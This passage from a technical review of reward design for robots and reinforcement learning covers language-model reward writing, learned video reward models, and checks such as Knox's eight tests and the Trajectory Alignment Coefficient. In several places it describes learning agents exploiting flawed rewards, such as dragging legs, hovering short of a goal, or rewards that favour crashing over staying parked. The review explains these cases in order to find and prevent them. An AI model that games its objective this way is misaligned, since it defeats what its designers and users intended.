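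On poor policies, the ratings from the vision-language model that judged the clips were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings were. On the best policies, the model's average error rose to about 0.42, while the human error stayed near 0.23. These differences are tentative, but they suggest that a loop relying on such a judge gets its least accurate feedback when the robot is performing well.

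### Revising the reward after watching the robot

Video can still reveal faults that a single score does not show. A four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, yet earn a high reward for moving forward. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch between the intended and the learned behaviour a *behavioural gap*.

After each round of training, one system has a video model watch the robot from several angles and describe what is still wrong. It stores this critique with the reward, the policy and the simulator's measurements in a tree of past experiments. A language model in three roles then plans the next experiment: the first proposes a change, the second looks for flaws in it, and the third decides which earlier reward to start from and what to alter. If a revision makes the robot perform worse, the system can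 return to an earlier reward instead of patching the latest one.

Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five older methods, including Eureka and Text2Reward, on seven tasks with simulated robots. For three of the tasks (a sideways crab crawl, a spider-like creep and a canter), people also watched pairs of videos and chose the one that better matched the description. Leaving out ties and pooling all five older methods, they preferred ROOT's robot in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. Since 51% is close to even and some of the older methods were weak, ROOT may not have beaten the best of them on every task.

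The stored history seems to matter a great deal. Removing it cut average accuracy on the same three tasks from 51% to 11%, and also removing the video critique cut it to 2%. However, the researchers measured the variation between repeated runs of each chosen policy, not between repeated searches for a reward, so some of the difference may come from one lucky or unlucky search.

A separate panel of three vision-language models also scored the finished policies, and some of its scores were clearly wrong. It gave one rival's trotting policy 3.94 out of 5, although that policy had 0.0% accuracy on a measure combining staying upright, speed, foot contacts and smoothness. Sadikoglu and colleagues therefore read the panel's scores alongside physical measurements and human choices.

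ROOT's trotting policy also worked on a real four-legged robot, where it stepped more regularly than the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained with a hand-written reward. But the description used for the simulated trot specified "a two-beat diagonal pattern" and named the pairs of legs that should move together, which most owners of a robot dog would not think to write. If they asked only for the robot to walk nicely, the gait would depend on how the video model interpreted "nicely".

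### Comparing imagined outcomes from a description

ROOT has to train a new policy to test each reward, which is slow in a simulator and could be dangerous on a real robot. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, which finishes the reward before any training starts. The language model proposes features and then answers comparison questions about them, much as a person would, instead of writing the reward outright.

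First, two copies of a language model, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss in a structured conversation what people might care about and which of those things the system can measure. They then write code for a small set of features and guess a realistic range for each. Next, the software makes up trajectories by drawing a random total for every feature from its range, which it can do without working out how a robot would produce these totals. A language model reads the user's description and picks the better of two made-up trajectories that differ in at most two features. The software works out the weights from many such choices.

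For the coffee arm, one question might offer a path of 1.4 m with 1 second close to the person, or a path of 2.0 m with none. If the model picks the longer path, 1.4 + p is more than 2.0, so p is above 0.6. If the software allows values up to 3, it could next lengthen the second path to 3.0 m, because that path is better if p is above 1.6 and the shorter one is better if p is below 1.6. Like the methods that question people, the software looks for pairs of paths whose ranking varies most across the remaining weights.

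Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They ranked 500 real trajectories by the true reward and by the learned one, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings. EARS usually did better than a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description. For an insulin reward that put the patient's health first, τ was 0.85 with EARS and 0.27 with direct writing. For one that put more weight on the cost of treatment, τ was 0.89 and 0.79. The exception was a traffic reward that balanced speed against safe distances, for which τ was close to zero with EARS and 0.27 with direct writing.

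A longer description didn't reliably help the direct method. For the health-first insulin reward, τ was 0.16 with no description of the objective, 0.27 with a realistic one, and 0.21 with a very detailed one that a model had written after reading the true reward's code. These are averages of three runs with large errors, so their order means little. But if a detailed description were enough to get the weights right, 0.21 should have been much higher. Turning a description into weights seems to be a separate difficulty from writing the description, and answering many small questions is one way to deal with it.

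However, the model's answers can't contain information about the user that the description lacks. "Don't crowd me" doesn't specify whether avoiding a second of closeness is worth a 3 m detour, so the model has to estimate what a typical person would want. Language models also wrote the descriptions in these tests, and no human users took part. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a study with domain experts, partly to test whether people can understand imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible.

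### Instructions about order and manner

Some instructions are hard to turn into a reward however clear they are. Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry apples and eggs to the sink, alternating between the two, and keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't reflect whether the robot chose correctly unless the state records what it delivered last. The state may also be the same whether an empty-handed robot is on its way to an egg or an apple, in which case the reward can't penalize going near the stool only when the robot is fetching an egg.

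Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, use two rewards instead of one:

choice of subtask: r_H(previous subtask, state, next subtask)

manner of doing it: r_L(state, current subtask, action)

The first reward function can reward the robot for fetching an egg after an apple. The second can penalise it for going near the stool while its current subtask is to fetch an egg. A language model writes the code for both, and the software adds them to existing rewards for completing the task. In the simulated kitchen with the stool, 62.5% of the policies that completed the task also followed both instructions as well as possible, compared with none when the model wrote a single reward function.

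Qian and colleagues also recruited 30 non-experts to rate videos from two other simulated settings on a scale from 1 to 5. In a rescue task, the robot was supposed to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. Policies from the two-part rewards scored 4.76 for this, and those from single rewards scored 2.42. For chopping salad ingredients in a given order, the scores were 4.47 and 1.70. The two kinds of reward led to similar ratings for avoiding danger zones while carrying supplies, which makes sense because the state already shows whether the robot is carrying something.

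The researchers wrote the instructions, and the participants only judged the results. For the two-part method, the researchers also separated the wishes about order from those about manner, while the single-reward method received one combined description. Clearer instructions may therefore explain some of the difference between the methods. A user would also depend on a practitioner to divide the job into suitable subtasks.

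### Rewards from video and one sentence

All the methods so far produce code, which needs measurements such as the laptop's position. These are known exactly in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. A *general reward model* avoids this problem. It is a neural network that scores how well the robot is doing directly from a video and an instruction.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train such a network to estimate progress. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T, so it rises steadily to 1. If the instruction describes a different task, the target is 0 throughout. The network also needs examples of failure, which the researchers create by playing part of a video backwards. For example, a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup might play forwards to frame 60 and then backwards to frame 40. The robot then appears to drop the cup, and the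 target rises to 0.6 before falling to 0.4.

The robot's reward at each step is this estimate of progress, plus a bonus when it succeeds. If the bonus is too small, the robot could get more reward by hovering just short of the goal than by reaching it. With γ = 0.95 and no time limit, staying at 90% progress forever returns 0.9/(1 − 0.95) = 18, while finishing at once returns 1 plus the bonus, so the bonus would have to be more than 17. A time limit lowers this figure, but whoever sets the bonus still has to add up rewards over a whole trajectory, which many of Booth and colleagues' experts failed to do.

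ReWiND needs a large public collection of robot recordings, plus about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the place where the robot will work. After that, the user describes a new task in a sentence and the robot practises. In tests on a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person still had to reset the scene after every attempt and signal when the robot had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also found that the reward model's estimates didn't follow the robot's progress in a successful demonstration of the arms scrubbing a plate, probably because the sponge was partly hidden and the public recordings included no two-armed robots.

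In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) present a reward model that requires less from the user. They trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts. Nobody has to decide how far a failed attempt got, because the model also learns by comparing failed attempts with successful ones. On a real arm, practice with this reward raised success from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With an older reward model, success reached only 55%, partly because that model often gave the full reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. Robometer also detected success by itself, so people only had to put the objects back.

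Both models are much better suited to teaching a robot what to do than how to do it. Every successful demonstration has a final target of 1, so a delivery that passes over the laptop has the same target as one that goes round it. Robometer's training comparisons pair successes with failures, recordings of different tasks with each other, and forward videos with rewound ones. None of this teaches the model to prefer one successful delivery over another for keeping its distance from the person. A user could add "without passing over the laptop" to the instruction, but the experiments mostly tested short commands about objects and places.

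Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no direct measurement of contact force or grip security, and that they didn't train it to recognise safety-critical states. The model would probably have had the same trouble with the 3 kN scratch as the human raters had with other Assistax clips. A hospital could use such a model to teach a robot to fetch a blanket, but would need a separate limit on force before letting the robot touch a patient.

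### What the sentence leaves to the model

With these methods, a lay user no longer has to fill in a table, move sliders or learn what a discount rate is, which was the hardest part of the older interfaces. A language model may also suggest things the user forgot, such as the household cat. EARS includes a conversation for this purpose, but nobody has yet tested whether it covers what real users care about.

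But the user's sentence still doesn't contain any weights, so the model has to choose them. Suppose it is given "Bring me the coffee, keep it away from my laptop and don't crowd me" and chooses c = 5 and p = 2. Then the arm takes path C in the first room, and both the user and a video judge would approve. In the second room, B has a total penalty of 3.4 and C has 4.0, so the arm takes B and passes close to the person. Revising the reward further in the first room wouldn't expose the problem, because the arm already behaves correctly there.

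The user could write a longer description, but to know what to add, they would have to foresee the second room and notice expectations that seem too obvious to mention. Someone who asks for a scratch, for example, wouldn't think to add that it shouldn't hurt. Task descriptions usually state what to achieve and leave out much of how. Bird's-Eye View predicts that language models will widen the gap between score and naturalness as the methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

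There is little evidence about what lay people would write. In the 2026 studies of reward writing, the descriptions came from researchers or language models. The closest comparison is *SkillComposer* (2026), in which novices prompted a robot that prepares a meal and feeds someone. They wrote their own prompts and could send as many as they liked, but they were programming the robot's actions, not its reward.

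The methods that write code still need a practitioner to build a simulator with a laptop and a person in it and make the relevant measurements available to the program. They also need substantial computing. In the BIRD experiments, one search for a humanoid reward took about 24 hours of processor time on a data-centre graphics processor, and one for an Assistax reward took seven to eight. A company could use the resulting reward in thousands of robots that do the same job, but this much computing would be excessive for one household's wishes about coffee.

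Language models let lay users take part in reward design again, but mainly by stating a wish and judging the result. Users can easily tell whether an arm came too close, but they struggle to judge force from a video. The software could make better use of them by asking them a few of the questions that EARS puts to a language model. A single choice between paths B and C in the second room would show whether p is above or below 2.6, which can't be worked out from "don't crowd me".

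## Checking a reward function, whether written or learned

Showing someone paths B and C in the second coffee room can also test the arm's existing weights. If the person picks the path the arm would not have taken, the weights are wrong for that room, whether an expert typed them, a user set them with sliders or a language model chose them. The test needs only the return of each path, so a designer can run it before hours or days of training.

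### Eight checks on 19 driving papers

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the publications in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. Failing any one of four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning. The table lists the checks in an order a designer could follow.

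| Check | What the designer does | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | Write down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and what ends a trial | Warning |
| Missing features | List the outcomes people care about and look for each one in the reward | Warning |
| Redundant features | Look for outcomes that two terms both count | Warning |
| Unsafe shaping | Look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result | Fault |
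| Order of outcomes | Compare the returns of two drives that everyone would rank the same way | Fault |
| Acceptable risk | Work out how often the car can crash before staying parked earns more | Fault |
| Loopholes | After training, look for bad behaviour that raises the return | Fault |
| Trial and error | Ask whether anyone changed the reward only to make training work | Warning |

Only one of the ten papers fully described everything in the first row. These details matter because a penalty of 0.01 per step is 0.1 per second for a car that acts ten times a second, but 0.01 per second for one that acts once a second.

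A feature missing from a reward function gets no weight. If a car's reward covers progress but not comfort, the car can accelerate and brake hard without penalty. Features that overlap may get more weight than the designer intended. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car. Deleting one of them doesn't solve the problem, because only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear.

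Shaping appeared in 13 of the 19 publications, and arguably in two more. The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake or steer straight. Such advice is sometimes bad. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of them kept it separate from the true reward. In one, Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated racing car failed to take the best line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

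### A crash that earns more than staying parked

To check whether the reward functions ranked outcomes correctly, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. People would presumably prefer the second outcome. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

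This happens when rewards for progress add up to more than the penalty for a collision. In a reward by Min and colleagues (2019), which Knox reproduces on a slide, the car earns (v − 40)/40 at each step for a speed of v km/h between 40 and 80, and loses 10 if it collides. At 60 km/h it earns 0.5 per step, so 20 steps of driving offset the collision penalty. Discounting, which Knox and colleagues left out of their comparison, would make the problem worse, because the penalty comes after the progress rewards and so counts for less.

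The two rewards that passed this test could still have the wrong attitude to risk. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These numbers put the three outcomes in the right order. But a car never chooses between a certain success and a certain crash. It chooses between staying parked and setting off with some probability p of arriving safely. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which the two choices have the same average return:

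p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−50) = 0, so p = 50/60 ≈ 0.83

Under this reward, driving is better than staying at home as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If it crashes on one trip in ten, its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, compared with 0 for staying at home.

To compare such figures with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into distance per crash:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

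The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, here 5, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. With 10 km trips, the car may crash once every 55 km.

Under all nine published rewards, a car that crashed as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Under the strictest, this would be true even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, because Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group and multiplied it by 37 to account for alcohol, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

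A designer can find a suitable penalty by reversing the calculation. If the standard is one crash per million kilometres and a 10 km trip still earns 10, a crash needs a return of about −1,000,000. Knox warns that this can fail if the learning software clips rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, the crash penalty becomes −1 and the trip reward becomes 1, so the car could crash on every second trip and still break even.

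A reasonable objection to large penalties is that a car that is still learning crashes often, so it may correctly learn never to move, and then it can't improve. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car gets better. The small penalty is then a temporary training aid, and the task itself doesn't change.

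### Checks after training

After training a robot, the designer can check its reward function for loopholes. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded drive that contains some unwanted behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculating the return of each version. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. If the edited version does, the fault is more likely to lie in the learning, and changing the reward would be a mistake.

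Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them. All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward had used trial and error. This method risks overfitting, but Knox and colleagues accept it when the designer is tuning a separate shaping function, or when watching the robot has changed the designer's mind about what counts as success.

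A later review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found many of the same weaknesses. Most of the driving rewards it examined simply add up their terms, with no way to resolve conflicts between safety and progress. Nine publications left out comfort. In the simplest safety terms, a slow bump gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some progress terms reward any distance covered, so a car can be rewarded for driving away from its destination. None of the rewards adapted to context, such as whether the car was in a city or on a motorway.

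Penalties for lost time can also make crashing score better than waiting when something blocks the road. A reward by Isele and colleagues (2018), one of the two that ranked staying parked above crashing, subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision. Waiting 1,000 steps therefore loses as much reward as a collision.

Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating a driving reward other than the eight checks. They consider these hard to apply by hand, because nobody can work through every traffic situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving. As a first step towards automating the checks, they suggest using software that generates critical traffic scenes.

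### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Comparing the order of two outcomes gives a yes or a no. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues turned many such comparisons into one number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward ranks them by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

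P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's τ, so it ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The driving returns from the risk check make a small example. The coefficient can also rank gambles, by their average return.

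| Behaviour | Person's rank | Return | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Staying parked | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Driving with a 10% chance of a crash | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Certain crash | 4 | −50 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The rankings order five pairs the same way and differ on whether the risky drive is better than staying parked. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

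Some older measures compare a reward with the true one, which a designer doesn't have, and others give only a pass or fail. The coefficient avoids both problems. It also stays the same if the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number, or adds potential-based shaping to trajectories that share a starting point, because neither change alters the preferences the reward expresses.

Its main weakness is that every pair counts equally. If the designer adds eight ordinary drives to the four behaviours and the reward ranks them all correctly, 65 of the 66 pairs agree. The coefficient rises to 0.97, although the reward still favours a car that crashes on one trip in ten. A designer should therefore examine which pairs disagree as well as the score, and run the crash and risk checks separately.

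The score also depends on which trajectories the person ranks. Suppose the person at the table prefers C to B and B to A in both coffee rooms, and the arm has c = 0.6 and p = 0.7. In the first room, the costs put the paths in the same order, so the coefficient is 1. In the second, the costs rank C last, so two of the three pairs disagree with the person's ranking and the coefficient is −0.33. Checking only the first room would make the weights look perfect.

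Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that differ widely, such as recordings of agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty task, the coefficients from 12 such trajectories correlated closely with those from 1,200, though a harder task may need more. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for a racing game and tested whether the coefficient could predict which trained cars would drive better. It needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than guessing, and their system collected just 10 per round. The comparisons came from a vision-language model that agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. The noise in these answers probably raised the number of comparisons needed.

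### Eleven practitioners with and without the score

In Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 experiment, practitioners chose correctly between two rewards 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 41%. In a third condition, which added a chart of how the expert and each reward had ranked the trajectories, the rate was 95%.

The score also reduced average workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale, which the paper rounds to a 1.5-fold reduction. Nine of the 11 participants found the information most useful in one of the two conditions with the score. Most liked the version with the chart best, and one said it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". Two people liked the score alone least because it gave too little detail.

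Choosing a reward took about 11 minutes on average without the score and under six with it, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also excludes the time needed to rank the trajectories.

Participants saw a score for each of two rewards, so they could do well simply by picking the reward with the higher score. The 93% is therefore mainly evidence that the score identifies rewards that train good agents, and weaker evidence that people understood the rewards better. The conditions also favoured the score, because the "expert" ranking came from the task metric itself and so contained no mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues caution that the score can mislead the designer if the ranking doesn't reflect what the person wants.

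In the 2026 experiment with the simulated lunar lander, the score again helped, and the practitioners who saw it reported a 30% lower workload. But they still adjusted the weights dozens of times, so Muslimani and colleagues also had software maximise the coefficient directly. A count of pairs changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a smooth version:

average over pairs of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

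G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a large α makes it almost a step function. Because no pair can contribute less than −1, one badly mistaken answer has a limited effect. On three simulated tasks, the rewards learned this way did at least as well as those from the usual method.

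After such training, a high coefficient on the same comparisons is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good, so the designer has to leave some comparisons out of the training and calculate the coefficient on those.

### Learned weights that look right

Researchers often test reward learning on simulated users, whose true weights they know. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, divide the usual measures of success into two main groups. Some compare the learned weights with the true ones, for instance by the angle between the two weight vectors. Others measure regret, which is how much true reward is lost by the behaviour that the learned weights produce. Both can mislead, as the coffee arm shows.

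Suppose the person's true weights are c = 2 and p = 3. The arm should then take path C in both rooms, at a cost of 2.0 in the first and 4.0 in the second. Path B in the second room has a true cost of 4.4.

| Learned weights | Error in c and p | Regret in the first room | Regret in the second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2, p = 3.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| c = 2, p = 2.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| c = 0.6, p = 0.7 | 1.4 and 2.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

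The weights in the top two rows are equally close to the true weights, but only one pair keeps the arm away from the person in the second room. The weights in the bottom row are much further off, yet they lose no more than those in the middle row. The three pairs can't be told apart by their regret in the first room.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give a similar example with a robot that drives along smooth curves and weighs the length of its route against the jerkiness of its movement. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The first estimate is 0.4 and 0.6 and the second is 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally close to the true weights, whether measured by angle or by squared error. For one goal, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. For another goal, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second 0, so which estimate is better depends on the goal.

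They also prove that weights can be almost perfect by the angle measure while the loss of true reward has no upper limit. Suppose the coffee arm uses p = 2.5 instead of 3. It then refuses a detour of more than 2.5 m to save a second near the person, although the person would accept one of up to 3 m. This mistake loses at most 0.5 of true reward for each second of closeness, but it could lose 50 in a job with 100 seconds near people. A small error in a weight is therefore harmless only if the robot never meets large amounts of the feature.

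To find out how common the problem is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random weights for simulated navigation, driving and drink-serving tasks, and treated each set in turn as an estimate of the others. The average correlation between the angle measure and the share of true reward collected was only 0.41 to 0.45. Reward in one scene predicted reward in another fairly well for serving drinks (average correlation 0.80), but poorly for navigation (0.44) and driving (0.48). These figures show that neither measure is enough by itself, but they don't measure how often published results are wrong, because real learning algorithms don't produce random weights.

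Similarity to an expert's reward may not indicate quality either. Ma and colleagues compared the racing rewards they generated with one that experts had refined over a long period to beat top human players. A reward's similarity to the experts' was almost unrelated to how well its car raced (a correlation of −0.18), and in three of ten runs the final car finished higher on average than the experts' car.

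With simulated users, the best check is to measure regret in several scenes not used for learning, as Ratner and colleagues did in their slider experiments. A real person's true reward is unknown, so the designer can instead hold back some of the person's answers and see whether the learned reward predicts them. The held-back questions should come from different rooms, since any of the three pairs of weights in the table would correctly predict that the person chooses C in the first room. Knox and colleagues add that their checks also work on learned rewards, and that nobody should trust a learned reward blindly when safety is at stake.

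### Whether people can read a reward

People could easily catch some of these faults if they could read a reward function and predict what the robot will do. Whether they can do this seems to depend on the task. Lay people did well with the small score tables of Rani and colleagues, while practitioners struggled with the four numbers of a Hungry Thirsty reward.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish two abilities that a reader needs: understanding which features count and how much, and using that knowledge to predict behaviour. A full list of features and weights helps with the first, unless it is too long to keep in mind or the features mean nothing to the reader, but it may help little with the second.

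Someone can understand that the coffee arm will travel an extra 0.7 m to avoid one second near them and still be surprised when it passes their shoulder in the second room. To predict that, they would also need to know that the detour there is 2.6 m longer. A more useful explanation would tell them that the arm will come close if keeping away would add more than 0.7 m to its path for each second near them that it avoids. The arm could then show its path in both rooms.

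Sanneman and Shah list several ways to shorten or replace the full list. The robot can present only the most important features, or combine technical ones into a concept that people recognise. It can demonstrate its best and worst behaviour, or highlight the moments when a wrong action would have the worst consequences. It can also show how much each feature contributes to the expected return of each action. If the reward is a neural network with no readable features, demonstrations may be the only practical choice.

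They also propose four tests of whether an explanation has worked. The person describes in their own words how the robot decides, picks the features it uses from a list that includes false ones, chooses the trajectory it would rate highest, and demonstrates what they think it would do. The last two are especially important for an end user, who may describe the weights correctly and still predict the wrong path. Sanneman and Shah expected lists of features to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations in complex ones, but their paper proposes the experiment without reporting results.

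Converting a reward to money can make it easier to understand, because people already have a sense of what a dollar is worth. Suppose a passenger would pay $20 for the trip that earns a return of 10. Each unit of return is then worth $2, so the penalty of 50 for a crash is equivalent to $100. Most people could object to that figure without understanding reinforcement learning. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If one crash in a thousand were fatal, the deaths alone would make an average crash cost $11,600.

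### What a passenger or patient can check

End users can check outcomes that no sensor records. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The car stops safely, so a collision term adds no penalty, but for a moment the passenger doesn't know whether the driver has seen the danger. Only the passenger can report that uncertainty, and a practitioner who has never ridden in the car might not think to ask about it.

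Users can also test whether a feature measures what they value. A natural measure of a car's progress is the share of its route that it completes. By this measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels. How bad it is to stop short also depends on the errand, because a passenger on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may only want a snack.

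A designer can collect such judgements by asking users to rank a few recorded or simulated trips, including some that went wrong, and then compare the rankings with the returns. The users don't need to see any weights. The designer could also ask for a rating after each ride, but this interrupts people and the ratings may be biased. Whether a passenger chooses the same service again might be better evidence, though it arrives too late to prevent the first bad ride.

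Practitioners have to do some checks themselves. A user can't tell from watching a robot that its reward contains shaping, or that the software clips the penalty for a crash. Rare events are just as hard to judge, because a passenger could take hundreds of pleasant rides in a car that crashes far too often. Contact can also be hard to see, and the human raters in BIRD often couldn't judge it from video. Practitioners also need to check for dangerous outcomes before any user meets the robot. A patient would notice a painful scratch immediately, but a practitioner should have measured and limited the force by then.

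The person using the robot also cannot speak for everyone it affects. Knox and colleagues say a driving reward should reflect the interests of pedestrians, cyclists and local residents, among others. In a care home, the resident waiting for coffee may rank path B first because it is quick, while the neighbour whose chair it passes ranks it last. A single coefficient calculated from their combined answers would hide this conflict, so the designer should calculate a separate coefficient for each person and see where they disagree.
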